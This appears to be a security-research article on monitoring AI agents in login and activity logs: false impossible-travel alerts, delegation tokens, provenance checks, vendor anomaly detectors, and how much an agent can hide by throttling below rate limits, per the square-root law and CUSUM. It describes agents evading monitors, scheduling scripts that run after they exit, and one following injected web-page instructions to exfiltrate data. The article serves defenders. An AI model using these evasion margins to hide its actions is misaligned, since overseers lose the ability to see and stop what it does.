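Okta, which handles logins for other companies' applications, doesn't consider it its job to limit simultaneous sessions. Iske explains that Okta's users expect to work from several browsers and devices, and that the application they're logging in to should set any limit. A security guide that Okta developed with the US Department of Defense marks AC-10 as "not applicable" to Okta's service.

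### A person in Berlin and an agent in Virginia

Suppose an employee in Berlin logs in to their company's document system at 9:00. At 9:10 they ask a cloud agent to compare three contracts and enter their password in a browser that the agent controls from a data centre in Ashburn, Virginia. The agent starts three sub-agents (further agent instances), and each reads one contract in its own session under the employee's login.

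The account now has five sessions, one in Berlin and four in Ashburn, Virginia. The two places are about 6,700 km apart, or seven and a half hours by plane.

| Check | What it finds | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Travel speed | 6,700 km in 10 minutes, or 40,000 km/h | Nobody travelled |
| Limit of two sessions | Five open sessions | One person and four agent instances are working |
| New country or device | A first login from the United States, on an unknown machine | The agent's provider runs its browsers there |
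| Human limit on actions | Several documents opened in the same second | The sub-agents are working in parallel |

All four checks can fire even though nobody has used the account without permission, since the employee asked for the work and may read the contracts. Every alert is therefore false as a sign of account theft. If the company forbids a third session, though, the session-limit alert does identify a real breach of its policy.

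Requiring a second suspicious signal doesn't help here, because the agent causes all of them, much as a VPN with an exit abroad can.

Even a few such agents would noticeably increase the number of false alerts. The imaginary company with a million sessions a day had nine correct travel alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If 500 employees each used a cloud agent once a day and each use set off one false alert, false alerts would rise to about 1,500 and precision would fall from 0.9% to 0.6%.

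Microsoft's travel check probably wouldn't fire, because it excludes addresses that belong to cloud providers. Elastic's rule excludes background sign-ins, but it could fire if an employee types a password into the agent's browser, because that produces an ordinary interactive login.

An agent running on the employee's own computer would not set off a travel check. Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector* describes a connector that runs on each user's machine and fetches their email and files directly from that device.

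### Do these false alerts happen in practice?

Cloud agents with their own logged-in sessions are already on sale. OpenAI began letting the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work sign in to websites on August 25, 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. When the agent reaches a login page, the user types their password into a form. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the password goes directly to the remote browser without the model seeing it, and the session stays available for later tasks until it expires. The browser keeps working after the user shuts down their computer, so the website may record activity while the user is asleep.

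Nobody seems to have published a count of the travel alerts that such agents cause, but other software sets off similar ones. Portnox's *How to avoid impossible travel alerts in Entra ID* warns customers that the company's cloud service can trigger Microsoft's travel alert when it handles multi-factor authentication. To reduce false positives, the monitoring company Datadog changed its travel rule in September 2025 to exclude corporate VPNs and 1Password service accounts, which belong to software rather than people.

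The best figures on agents and false alerts cover all types of security alert. Fishbein (2026, *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from customers of the security company Intezer. About 73,000 involved AI tools, and the monthly count of these rose 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein classified 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as real security risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. The attacks were mainly phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait, and none of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent.

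Most of these alerts came from coding agents on employees' computers, so they don't show how often a travel check would be wrong. Intezer also sorted the alerts itself, so any attack it failed to recognise would count as noise. But the false alerts have the same cause as in the Berlin example. An agent acts with its user's credentials, so the log attributes its actions to the user, who may know nothing about them. Activity that a user didn't recognise used to be a strong sign of an intruder. Fishbein now advises analysts to check first whether an agent was responsible, and companies to run agents in isolated environments, where their actions are easier to distinguish from the user's.

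### How login systems record an agent acting for someone

Much of the confusion in the Berlin example arises because the agent presents itself as the employee. The usual remedy is an on-behalf-of token. A token is data that a program sends with each request to show that it has access. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, describes how a login system issues the on-behalf-of kind. The agent sends the login system its own credential and the user's token, and receives a new token that identifies the user in one field and the agent in another. If the agent reuses the user's token instead, no one can tell from the log which of them acted.

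The agent field can also hold a chain of identities, so a sub-agent's token could name the employee, the main agent and the sub-agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cautions that recording this chain doesn't restrict anyone in it, so a sub-agent that needs one contract may still be able to open every contract.

Microsoft's login service, Entra, now labels agents in its logs, and administrators can filter sign-ins by whether they involve an agent. Microsoft distinguishes a blueprint, the template for an agent, from an agent identity, which represents a specific running instance. Many agent identities can share one blueprint.

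The records still need some interpretation. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber traced an email that a test agent had sent on Graeber's behalf in May 2026. The sign-in record listed Graeber as the user, Ashburn, Virginia, as the location, and the agent, "Agent001", as the application. No field recorded that the agent was acting for a person, so Graeber had to infer it from two others, one showing that an agent identity was involved and one showing that the account belonged to a non-agent.

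The record also marked multi-factor authentication as complete because the token carried over an earlier check. This mark therefore doesn't prove that the person was present when the agent signed in.

An analyst who read only the user's name and location would wrongly conclude that Graeber had signed in from Virginia. Elastic's travel rule would avoid this error because it excludes the log of background sign-ins, where the agent's sign-in was recorded, but this also means the rule doesn't check the agent. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that companies' existing alert rules don't recognise the new labels, so security teams have to update those rules.

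A false alert about a person can also spread to their agents. One of Microsoft's risk detections flags any agent that signs in on behalf of a user the system considers risky. If a cloud agent made the Berlin employee appear to travel impossibly fast, and the system marked the employee as risky, the detection could then flag every declared agent that worked for them.

These labels don't help a website when an agent logs in with its user's password, as ChatGPT's cloud browser does, because the login identifies only the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that agents often impersonate users this way, particularly when they work through a browser.

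### One credential, one instance, one registered host

The travel check assumes that each account is used in only one place at a time. A company that runs its own agents can instead enforce a rule that each credential belongs to one agent instance and each instance runs on one registered host (a specific machine or cloud environment).

In the Berlin example, the employee, the main agent and the three sub-agents would then have five credentials. Their five sessions would not conflict, however far apart they were. An alert would mean that one of these conditions had failed:

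| Condition | What would break it | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| One credential belongs to one instance | Two instances use the credential at once | A new copy starts before the old one has stopped |
| One instance runs on one host | The instance appears on two hosts | The cloud platform moves it to another machine |
| The company has registered the host | A request comes from an unknown host | The register is out of date |

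If the login system enforces these conditions, legitimate use cannot violate them. The old tests for overlapping phone calls could expose a thief only while the customer was also using the phone. This check can raise an alert when a sub-agent's credential appears on an unregistered machine, even if the sub-agent has been idle all day.

Some of what the check needs already exists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving each agent a verifiable identity that lasts only minutes, and a separate token that names the person it acts for, the task and the tools it may use. The check needs an identity for each instance, because ten instances could share the name of an agent type, such as "procurement". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google Cloud's Vertex AI Agent Engine, which ties each agent's identity to a trusted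 environment so that agents can't reuse stolen credentials.

The base-rate problem remains, though. Suppose a company starts 100,000 agent instances a day and one in 10,000 runs on an unregistered host. The check would raise ten false alerts a day, or about 300 a month. If thieves copied one credential a month, only about 0.3% of the alerts would be correct. But these errors come from the company's own systems, so its engineers can find and fix them, whereas they have much less control over which VPN an employee uses in a hotel.

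### Amazon's alert for server credentials

Amazon's GuardDuty applies a simpler version of this rule to servers. When a customer rents a virtual server and gives it permission to use other Amazon services, the server receives temporary credentials, valid for at most six hours. GuardDuty raises an alert if someone uses those credentials from an address outside Amazon's cloud. Because servers don't travel, this is harder to explain innocently than a person's login from abroad.

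Until January 2022, GuardDuty's alert covered only addresses outside Amazon's cloud. GuardDuty then began to compare the AWS account that owns the requesting address with the account in which the server runs, and to raise an alert if they differ (AWS, 2022). According to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Enhances Detection of EC2 Instance Credential Exfiltration*, large companies had already built their own systems to detect such mismatches, but few organisations had the resources to do so. The check now also covers private network connections for some services.

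The alert can still be false. Some companies send all their traffic through a central network in another AWS account, or through a gateway in their own building, so a server's requests appear to come from elsewhere. An authorised employee may also copy the credentials to another machine to make legitimate requests, although AWS advises against it.

Customers can suppress alerts about addresses they trust. GuardDuty also learns common network layouts and stops raising alerts about expected activity, so the check relies partly on a baseline. AWS's documentation doesn't give a false positive rate.

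AWS seems to consider alerts about server credentials more reliable than alerts about people, judging by its severity ratings. It rates a server credential alert "high", or "medium" if the other account belongs to the same monitoring group. It rates the alert about a person's simultaneous logins around the world only "medium".

An agent that runs on one of these servers and uses the server's credentials would get the same protection, although GuardDuty wasn't built specifically for AI agents. The check covers only where the credentials are used, so an agent that deletes the wrong files while running on the expected server would not trigger it.

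### Tokens that work only with a key

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes how to tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key.

The program creates a private key and a public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key. When the program asks for a token, it signs the request, and the login system ties the token to the public key. The program must then sign a new proof for every request. Each proof covers the type and address of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving server checks the signature and refuses the request if the key or any of these details doesn't match.

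If someone copies a sub-agent's token to a machine in Singapore without the sub-agent's private key, a server that uses DPoP refuses the request. With a bearer token, the company might notice a second session and then have to work out who opened it. The DPoP check doesn't depend on where the request came from, so VPNs and central gateways don't cause false alarms.

A valid proof shows only that the sender can use the private key, not who the sender is or whether the request is sensible. Fett and colleagues stress that DPoP doesn't authenticate a program and can't protect a token from hostile code running inside the program that holds the key. If a company gives four agent instances the same key and token, the server can't tell them apart, so the one-instance rule still requires a separate key for each instance.

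### Signed requests from agents

DPoP requires a login system that issues the tokens, but an agent may visit thousands of websites that have no relationship with its provider. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for identifying agents to such sites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current draft, in which the provider publishes its public keys at a web address, and its agents sign their requests and include that address. A website fetches the keys and checks the signature.

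DPoP and message signatures use similar cryptography. Replying in 2025 to a suggestion to use DPoP, Meunier said it "would work as well", but he considered message signatures a better starting point because it was still unclear which parts of a request agents should sign.

A valid signature proves that someone with one of the keys published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. A website can then recognise the same provider's agents across visits, even if their IP addresses change. According to Meunier and Major, the signature doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

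Suppose the Berlin employee also uses the agent to check their bank account. If the bank sees a session from Virginia and recognises the provider's signature, it can treat the session as software rather than an impossible trip. But the signature doesn't show that this customer started the agent. The draft doesn't cover delegation, so the bank would need other evidence, such as an on-behalf-of token. The bank also can't use the signature to count instances, because a provider may sign for thousands of them with one key. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individuals, since websites could use those keys to track people.

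Some companies already use the system. OpenAI reports that the hosting company Vercel and the bot-detection company HUMAN automatically verify the signatures of ChatGPT's cloud browser.

But signing is voluntary, and most web requests are unsigned. Meunier and Major warn that you can't infer from a missing signature whether the sender is a person or a program, or whether it is trying to hide. An unsigned session from Virginia could belong to the customer on a VPN, to an agent the customer started, or to a thief.

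## What is impossible for an agent that is allowed to be there?

A declared agent can type at superhuman speed without raising suspicion, because it is known to be software, but its design makes other events impossible. A company that knows how its agent works can look for actions with no matching command from the language model, text that appeared faster than the model can generate it, effects that came before their causes, and activity after someone stopped the agent. Researchers have built systems that trace an agent's actions back to its model, but nobody seems to have measured how often any of these four checks would be wrong. Microsoft, Google and AWS mostly look for unusual behaviour instead, which is hard to define for an agent that exists for ten minutes or gets a new task every day.

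### Four contradictions in an agent's log

Suppose a company runs a declared agent that reads and pays invoices. We can make four assumptions based on how such an agent works, and a log can contradict each of them.

| Event in the log | Assumption it contradicts | Records the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| An action with no matching model call | The agent acts only when its model orders it to | All model calls and all actions, from separate sources |
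| Text that appears faster than the model can write | The agent's model wrote the text | Token counts, start and end times, number of instances, serving speed |
| An effect before its cause | The clocks agree and the log is complete | A time or sequence number for each event, and proof that one caused the other |
| Activity after the agent stopped | Stopping the agent ended all its access | The time of the stop, the expiry times of its credentials, and any jobs it scheduled |

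These events are impossible only if the assumptions are part of the design. If the automation software can make payments without calling the model, a payment with no model call doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

### Actions the model never ordered

Suppose a payment goes out under the invoice agent's name, but its model never issued a command to pay. Someone may have stolen the agent's credential, or malicious code in one of its tools may have made the payment.

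To notice this, the company needs a detailed record of each tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, lists these details as the tool the agent selected, the tool's input format, the values the agent passed, the result, and whatever later used that result.

The closest published version of this check is in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, by two Oracle engineers (Vispute and Kadam, 2026). Their agent investigates database failures and writes its own log of each step. Three other programs record what actually happens: one copies every message between the agent and its tools, one logs shell commands before they run, and one watches for changes to files. The agent can read these records but can't change them.

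After each session, a script compares the agent's log with the three independent records. An action found only in the records is hidden, and one found only in the log is fabricated. The script also checks for mismatched details, such as when the agent reported searching the Montreal region but had searched Ashburn. It combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, but Vispute and Kadam don't report how often it is wrong.

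Their script tests the agent's account of its work, not the model's commands. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, link actions to the model directly. Their system uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model before encryption and after decryption, and records the programs, files and network connections that the agent uses. It then links each action to a model response in three ways:

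- the agent, or a program it started, performed the action
- the action came shortly after the response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- the same file name, web address or command appears in both

This slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

The method fails when an agent arranges for something to happen later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that, at an attacker's request, writes a script and schedules it to run every hour. By the time the script first runs, the agent has exited. The computer's scheduler starts the script, so the agent's family of programs doesn't include it, and an hour is far longer than half a second. The script's connection to the attacker would seem to have no model call behind it, although the model ordered both the script and its schedule.

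Bao and colleagues solve this by giving each exchange with the model a numbered label, which the kernel attaches to any file the agent writes as a result. A program that later opens or runs the file receives the same label. In their test, the label connected the delayed script to the original request. The labels slowed the agent by 4.5% to 8%, depending on the task.

The tests covered only two attacks and didn't measure how often the labels were wrong. A missing label makes an innocent action look unauthorised. As with travel checks, even a small rate of such errors would produce many false alerts, because nearly all actions are legitimate. If labels spread too far through shared files, an intruder's action could carry one and appear to come from the model.

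Several other innocent causes can break the match between calls and actions. One command may start a script that downloads 2,000 invoices, so the check can require only that each action traces back to some call. The automation software may renew a login without a call from the model. A tool call may also time out after the server has completed it, and a simple retry then repeats the action, which could leave the company with two payments for one command. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checking whether the first attempt worked before trying again.

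The action may also differ from the model's command. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) describes five steps between a model and its tools, any of which can change a call without notice. A check that requires identical text would flag the altered call as one the model never made.

A more basic limit is that the check misses harmful actions the model itself requests. Zheng and colleagues tested an agent that was supposed to download and build a program. The agent followed instructions hidden in a web page and sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. Every step had a matching model call, so a search for actions without one would have found nothing. Their system detected the attack because a second language model reviewed the record and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task.

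### Text that appears too fast

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If one instance generates at most 100 tokens a second, it needs at least 50 seconds to write a 5,000-token report. A log that shows it starting and finishing the report within 10 seconds describes an impossible event, because that would take at least 500 tokens a second.

The minimum time is

T = (N − C) / (k · v)

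where N is the number of tokens in the text, C is the number that a tool copied from elsewhere, k is the number of instances writing at once, and v is the highest speed of each instance. The table shows how different explanations change the result.

| What happened | Calculation | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| One instance wrote everything at 100 tokens a second | 5,000 / 100 | 50 s |
| The provider served the model 2.5 times as fast | 5,000 / 250 | 20 s |
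| Five instances each wrote a fifth | 5,000 / (5 × 100) | 10 s |
| The provider served the model at 750 tokens a second | 5,000 / 750 | 6.7 s |
| A tool copied 4,500 tokens from an existing file | 500 / 100 | 5 s |

Only the first two explanations conflict with a log that shows 10 seconds. The others are ordinary events, so the check needs records that can rule them out.

Serving speed, the rate at which a provider's computers run the model, is the easiest of these to overlook because it can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes running some Claude models at up to 2.5 times their usual speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, at up to 750 tokens a second. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reported more than 1,000 tokens a second from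 a trillion-parameter model, about ten times its normal speed.

A limit can also become outdated even if the service doesn't change. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reported in November 2026 that a single session had reached 848 tokens a second, up from 596 about a month earlier on the same Nvidia rack. A company that had set its limit at 600 after the first test would have had false alerts by the second. Anthropic records in each response whether the model ran at fast or standard speed, which helps a check apply the right limit.

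Published speeds are a poor source for the limit because they are usually averages. The main figure in Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* averages several kinds of work over five days and includes the wait before the first token. Suppose a model waits 10 seconds and then writes 5,000 tokens in 40 seconds. Its published speed would be 100 tokens a second, but it writes at 125. If the company's log covers only the writing, a limit of 100 would flag a normal response.

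Speed also depends on the text. Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses the next few tokens and the model checks them. Predictable text, such as standard contract clauses, may therefore come out faster than average.

Hidden reasoning can cause the opposite error. A model may produce 15,000 tokens of reasoning that the user never sees before it writes the 5,000-token report. At 100 tokens a second, generating both takes at least 200 seconds. If the log shows 60 seconds, a check that counts only the report would find nothing wrong, because the report alone takes 50 seconds.

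Comparing token counts wouldn't depend on speed. If the report has 5,000 tokens but the provider recorded only 300 tokens of output, the model can't have written most of the report. The company would still have to find out whether a tool copied the rest from a legitimate file or someone else inserted it under the agent's name. Both the speed check and the token comparison are inferred from how models produce text, and neither has a published test.

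### Effects that come before their causes

A database can't answer an agent's query before the agent sends it, but a log can show the answer first because the clocks on the agent's and the database's computers may disagree. Fawcett and Provost's phone checks raised false alarms for the same reason.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, a founding paper on networks of computers, defined the order of events without using clocks. Event a "happened before" event b, written a → b, in any of these cases:

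- both are events in the same process (a single running program), and a comes first
- a is the sending of a message, and b is its receipt
- a happened before some third event, which happened before b

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Suppose the invoice agent starts two sub-agents, and each opens a different file. Neither action affects the other, so they can appear in the log in either order without contradiction. A check on event order should therefore compare only events that have a known link.

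Lamport then set a condition for clocks. If C(a) is the time that the system records for event a, then

if a → b, then C(a) < C(b)

The reverse isn't true, since an event with an earlier time may have had nothing to do with a later one.

Ordinary clocks can easily break this condition. Suppose an agent sends a query at exactly 12:00:00.000 and the database receives it 5 ms later. If the database's clock is 20 ms slow, its log will show that the query arrived at 11:59:59.985, which is 15 ms before the agent sent it. To prevent this, the clocks must agree to within the shortest time that a message takes:

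ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ

Here ε is the largest difference between any two clocks, κ is the largest error in the rate at which a clock runs, and μ is a lower limit on the time a message takes. Lamport put κ at no more than one part in a million for typical crystal clocks. Two clocks with that error in opposite directions drift 5 ms apart in about 42 minutes. A company therefore has to synchronise its clocks regularly, and its check should ignore any reversal smaller than the remaining error.

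Counters avoid the problem of inaccurate clocks because they don't measure time. Each computer increases its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message. A computer that receives a message sets its own counter higher than the attached value. Suppose the agent sends a query marked 41 to a database whose counter stands at 17. The database moves its counter to 42 and marks its answer 43. An answer marked 40 would break these rules, which would mean that the software was faulty or someone had altered the record.

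A counter can't account for messages that travel outside the system. In Lamport's example, someone makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who makes a second request. The network has no record of the call, so it may give the second request the lower number.

Suppose the invoice agent needs a manager's approval for every payment over $10,000, and the log shows such a payment at 10:00:05 and its approval at 10:00:40. The 35-second gap is far too large to be ordinary clock error. The payment may have bypassed the approval step, or the manager may have approved it by phone and entered the approval afterwards. If the payment system accepts only approvals already in the log, the phone call doesn't explain the payment, and something has gone wrong.

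The way a log records times can also make events appear out of order. Some automation software could start a tool as soon as the model has written the command, while the model is still writing the rest of its response. If the log records the response under its end time, the tool will appear to have started before the model wrote the command. The check therefore needs to account for whether each recorded time marks the start or the end of an event.

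### Activity after a stop

A stopped agent should do nothing, but the actions still possible depend on whether an engineer ended the program, disabled the agent's identity or cancelled its current task.

In *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, a guide for companies that build agents, AWS warns against stopping an agent without revoking its credentials, because someone can then restart it with the same identity and permissions. AWS recommends first saving the agent's memory, open sessions and unfinished operations as evidence, then denying its identity all permissions, and finally warning the systems that depend on the agent.

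Disabling an identity may not end its access at once. According to Microsoft, a disabled agent identity can't get new tokens. Suppose the invoice agent gets a one-hour token at 13:45 and an administrator disables its identity at 14:00. If the agent opens a file at 14:20, it may have used the old token, which some services would accept until 14:45. If it opens a file at 15:10, it should have no valid token left. Someone may have enabled the identity again, which would have restored all its old permissions without a new approval. Or the agent may have a credential the administrator didn't know about.

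An alert at 14:01 would therefore show only that access hadn't ended yet. An alert would indicate a supposedly impossible event only after every credential on record had expired. Even then, a message the agent had queued or a job it had scheduled beforehand could trigger the alert. The delayed script that Bao and colleagues studied would trigger this check every hour, but a backup that a user had asked an agent to set up would also trigger it every night.

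These innocent cases are worth investigating after an emergency stop because they show what the stop missed, but they are much less useful after an ordinary task. For example, an agent may finish a report at 17:00 and schedule a job to email it at 8:00 the next morning, as its user wanted. A company can reduce such alerts by requiring agents to register their scheduled jobs and by giving each task a credential that expires when the task ends. This check, too, is inferred and has no published test.

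### What Microsoft, Google and AWS look for

An agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page can do a lot of damage without doing anything its design rules out. Its model still generates each action, at a normal speed and in the right sequence. This may be why commercial products rely more on detecting anomalies than on checking for impossible events.

Microsoft's six detections for agents use different kinds of evidence:

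| Detection | What sets it off | What Microsoft compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent tries to reach something it doesn't usually access | The agent's baseline |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | The agent's baseline |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to open something it has no permission to use | The agent's permissions |
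| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in for a user whom the system considers risky | The user's risk rating |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches a known attack pattern | Microsoft's information about attacks |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised | The administrator's judgement |

None of these events is impossible. A failed access attempt comes closest, because the agent is not permitted that access, but the system is designed to refuse such attempts. Microsoft also says that agents usually lack the signals that help it judge people's logins, such as multi-factor authentication, a managed device and a location.

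Unless a company has a policy that blocks risky agents, Microsoft's service keeps issuing tokens to agents it has rated high risk.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Fast statistical models first flag unusual activity. A slower analysis then examines the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with a written explanation. The last layer checks individual tool calls and their inputs. Running the slow analysis only on flagged sessions saves money, but an attack that the fast models don't flag may never reach it. Customers have to apply for the service and let it read their agents' prompts and responses.

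Google also has fixed rules, some of which come close to testing an agent's design. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* includes one alert for a program that starts a command shell when it doesn't normally do so, and another for a program that came with the agent but changed while the agent was running. An agent's own programs shouldn't normally change during a task, so the change alone could serve as an impossible-event check. Google's rule fires only if the changed program is also known to be malicious. This probably prevents false alerts from agents that update their own software, but it would miss an attack that nobody has identified yet.

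AWS advises companies to choose separate measures for each agent. A customer-support agent might need a limit on outgoing emails or on how often it looks up other customers' records, while a coding agent might need a limit on the commands it runs. AWS warns that a general threshold will either raise false alarms or miss real problems. It also suggests scoring the quality of an agent's work, since a sudden drop may show that something is wrong before the activity counts do.

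Microsoft, Google and AWS publish no false positive rates or precision for these methods, so a customer can't tell in advance whether one alert in two will be correct or one in 1,000. Academic detectors have published scores, but they share the weakness of earlier bot studies. *TraceAegis* (2025), for example, learns which sequences of actions an agent normally performs and which conditions they satisfy, then looks for violations. Its precision and recall come from its own benchmark, where attacks may be far more common than in a working company. *TrajAD* (2026) checks an agent's steps as it works and halts the agent before its next step if it finds an anomaly, so each false positive would interrupt legitimate work.

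### Why agents are hard to baseline

Many agents don't run long enough to build the history that a baseline requires. *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from Exabeam, which sells behavioural monitoring, acknowledges that companies often create agents for a single operation and then shut them down. An agent instance that signs in once and finishes in ten minutes would never complete the learning period that Microsoft's "atypical travel" detection needs for people. Fixed rules can also miss short-lived agents. The program that collects evidence for Google's threat detection can take up to a minute to start, so an agent that finishes in 40 seconds might leave nothing to examine.

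A company can combine the histories of all instances of the same agent, but this can hide unusual activity in one of them. Suppose 300 invoice agents each sign in ten times a day, or 3,000 times in total. A thief takes over one of them and signs in another 200 times that day. That instance has now signed in 21 times as often as usual, but the total has risen by less than 7%, which could happen on any busy day.

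The company could instead compare each instance with the average instance. That would expose the thief's 210 sign-ins, but it works only if the instances do similar work. Exabeam points out that two runs of the same workflow may produce completely different sequences of actions, because the agent decides on each step as it goes. One invoice may need a single payment, while another has a wrong total and the agent has to check old emails, a contract and a supplier's website.

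Changes of task cause a similar problem over longer periods. If the company asks its invoice agents to help with an annual audit, they may open thousands of files they have never used before. Both of Microsoft's baseline detections could fire on the same morning, and both would be false alarms. They wouldn't confirm each other, because the new task caused both.

The four design checks don't need a history, so they can work on an agent's first action. But they require detailed knowledge of the agent, and a company that buys an agent from an outside provider may not know whether the agent's software retries failed calls or which serving speed it uses.

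Baselines probably work best for an agent that does one narrow job for months. If an agent has paid about 200 invoices every weekday since spring and has never opened a personnel file, the first time it opens one is worth an alert.

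## What does an agent gain by slowing down?

An agent can avoid any speed alert by throttling, or keeping its rate of actions below the limit. But it gets less done per hour, and a defender who adds up small excesses over normal activity for days or weeks may still catch it. In a standard mathematical model, slowing down lets the agent do more in total before an alarm, but only up to a point. These constraints on the agent fail if a single action can do the damage, and they weaken if normal activity is hard to predict or the agent can spread its work over many accounts.

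### What a fixed limit still prevents

Suppose an employee's account normally performs about 100 actions an hour, mostly opening customer records, and a tripwire fires at 200 an hour. An undeclared agent using the account tries to copy 500,000 records. At ten records a second, it would finish in about 14 hours, but the tripwire would fire within 20 seconds. At just under 200 records an hour, the agent would never trigger the tripwire, but it would need more than 100 days of nonstop copying.

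In the second case the tripwire has raised no alert, yet it has cut the agent's speed by more than 99%. A team that judged the rule by its alerts would think it useless. The harm that remains possible is at most

harm ≤ A · L · T · v

where A is the number of accounts the agent can use, L is the hourly limit for each account, T is the number of hours before someone stops the agent, and v is the most harm that one action can do.

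A rate limit bounds the damage only if the number of accounts and the damage per action are also limited. With 50 accounts, the agent could copy the same records in about 50 hours. Deleting a database or sending one large payment takes a single action, so a rate limit won't slow it down. The number of actions can also be a poor guide to their effect, since AlphaStar's capped rate still allowed more precise play than a person could manage at the same speed.

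Adding a daily limit can close part of the gap. An employee who works eight hours performs about 800 actions a day, but an agent that never stops could perform almost 4,800 under the hourly limit. A limit of 1,500 actions a day would lengthen the copying from about 100 days to 11 months.

A company has more control over its declared agents because its systems can refuse an action instead of only reporting it. If an agent's token expires after an hour and the server accepts at most 200 requests made with it, a thief who copies the token can take at most 200 actions.

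### How much can hide in normal variation

The company can't simply lower the limit to 101, because an honest employee's activity varies from hour to hour. If actions occur independently at a steady average rate, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The table shows how many extra actions fit within three standard deviations.

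| Hours counted | Normal total | Standard deviation | Extra actions within three deviations | Share of normal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 30% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

An agent that takes 100 times as long can hide ten times as many actions, but only a tenth as many per hour. Over 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, it could hide only about one action every three hours.

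Three standard deviations is a conventional cutoff. An agent that adds that much activity, 300 actions to an employee's usual 10,000, will still exceed the cutoff about half the time, because the employee's own activity varies around the average. Lowering the cutoff to 150 extra actions would catch this agent about 93% of the time, but it would also flag 7% of innocent accounts, which is far too many for most companies.

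Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels*, proved that the square-root limit holds wherever the company puts its cutoff. In their model, one person sends data packets at an average rate of λ per second for T seconds. A second person secretly adds packets, and a watcher who can see only the packets' timing tries to tell whether any are being added. The watcher can raise a false alarm or miss the added packets. If the watcher guessed at random, the probabilities of these two errors would add up to 1.

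The theorem has two halves. If the number of hidden packets is at most

ε · √(2λT)

then the two error probabilities add up to at least 1 − ε, whatever test the watcher uses. With 10,000 normal packets and ε = 0.1, about 14 hidden packets would leave the watcher hardly better off than guessing. With a million normal packets, the figure is about 141. Conversely, if the number of hidden packets grows faster than the square root of λT, a watcher who only counts packets can eventually make both errors as rare as they like.

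The first half assumes that the hidden packets also arrive at random times. An agent that added its actions on a fixed timer could leave a regular pattern, which a detector might find long before the total looked suspicious.

The more fragile assumption is that the watcher knows the normal rate and that it stays the same. Suppose the company knows only that the employee averages between 95 and 105 actions an hour. If the true average is 100, an agent that adds five an hour looks like a slightly busier employee. Counting for longer doesn't help, because the average stays within the expected range. The hidden total can therefore grow in proportion to time, from 500 actions in 100 hours to 50,000 in 10,000 hours.

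An agent has less room to hide when the watcher has a better baseline of normal activity. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) studies a hidden signal sent on top of public traffic that the watcher can partly predict and subtract. The square-root law still holds, but the amount that can be hidden is proportional to the variance left after the subtraction, including any prediction error. If this variance changes over time, the sender can hide most when it is largest.

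A company could subtract predictable activity in the same way, such as a report that an employee runs every Monday. This is probably easiest for declared agents, because the company may have a list of the tasks it gave them. It is harder for a busy employee whose work changes every week, and an undeclared agent could also hide the most activity in that employee's account.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

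A count over 100 hours works badly if the agent starts in hour 90, because the earlier normal hours dilute the evidence. CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids this by keeping a running total that drops back to zero when activity is normal.

Suppose the company wants to detect an agent that adds ten actions an hour to the usual 100. Each hour, it takes the new count, subtracts 105 (halfway between 100 and 110) and adds the result to the total:

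Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Xₙ − 105)

Xₙ is the count in hour n and Sₙ is the running total. Without the agent, the total tends to fall by five an hour and stays near zero. With the agent, it tends to rise by five an hour. Counts of 112, 99, 121, 108 and 117 would give totals of 7, 1, 17, 20 and 32. No single hour stands out, since each count is well below 130, but the total is climbing. An alarm level of about 80 would give roughly one false alarm a year.

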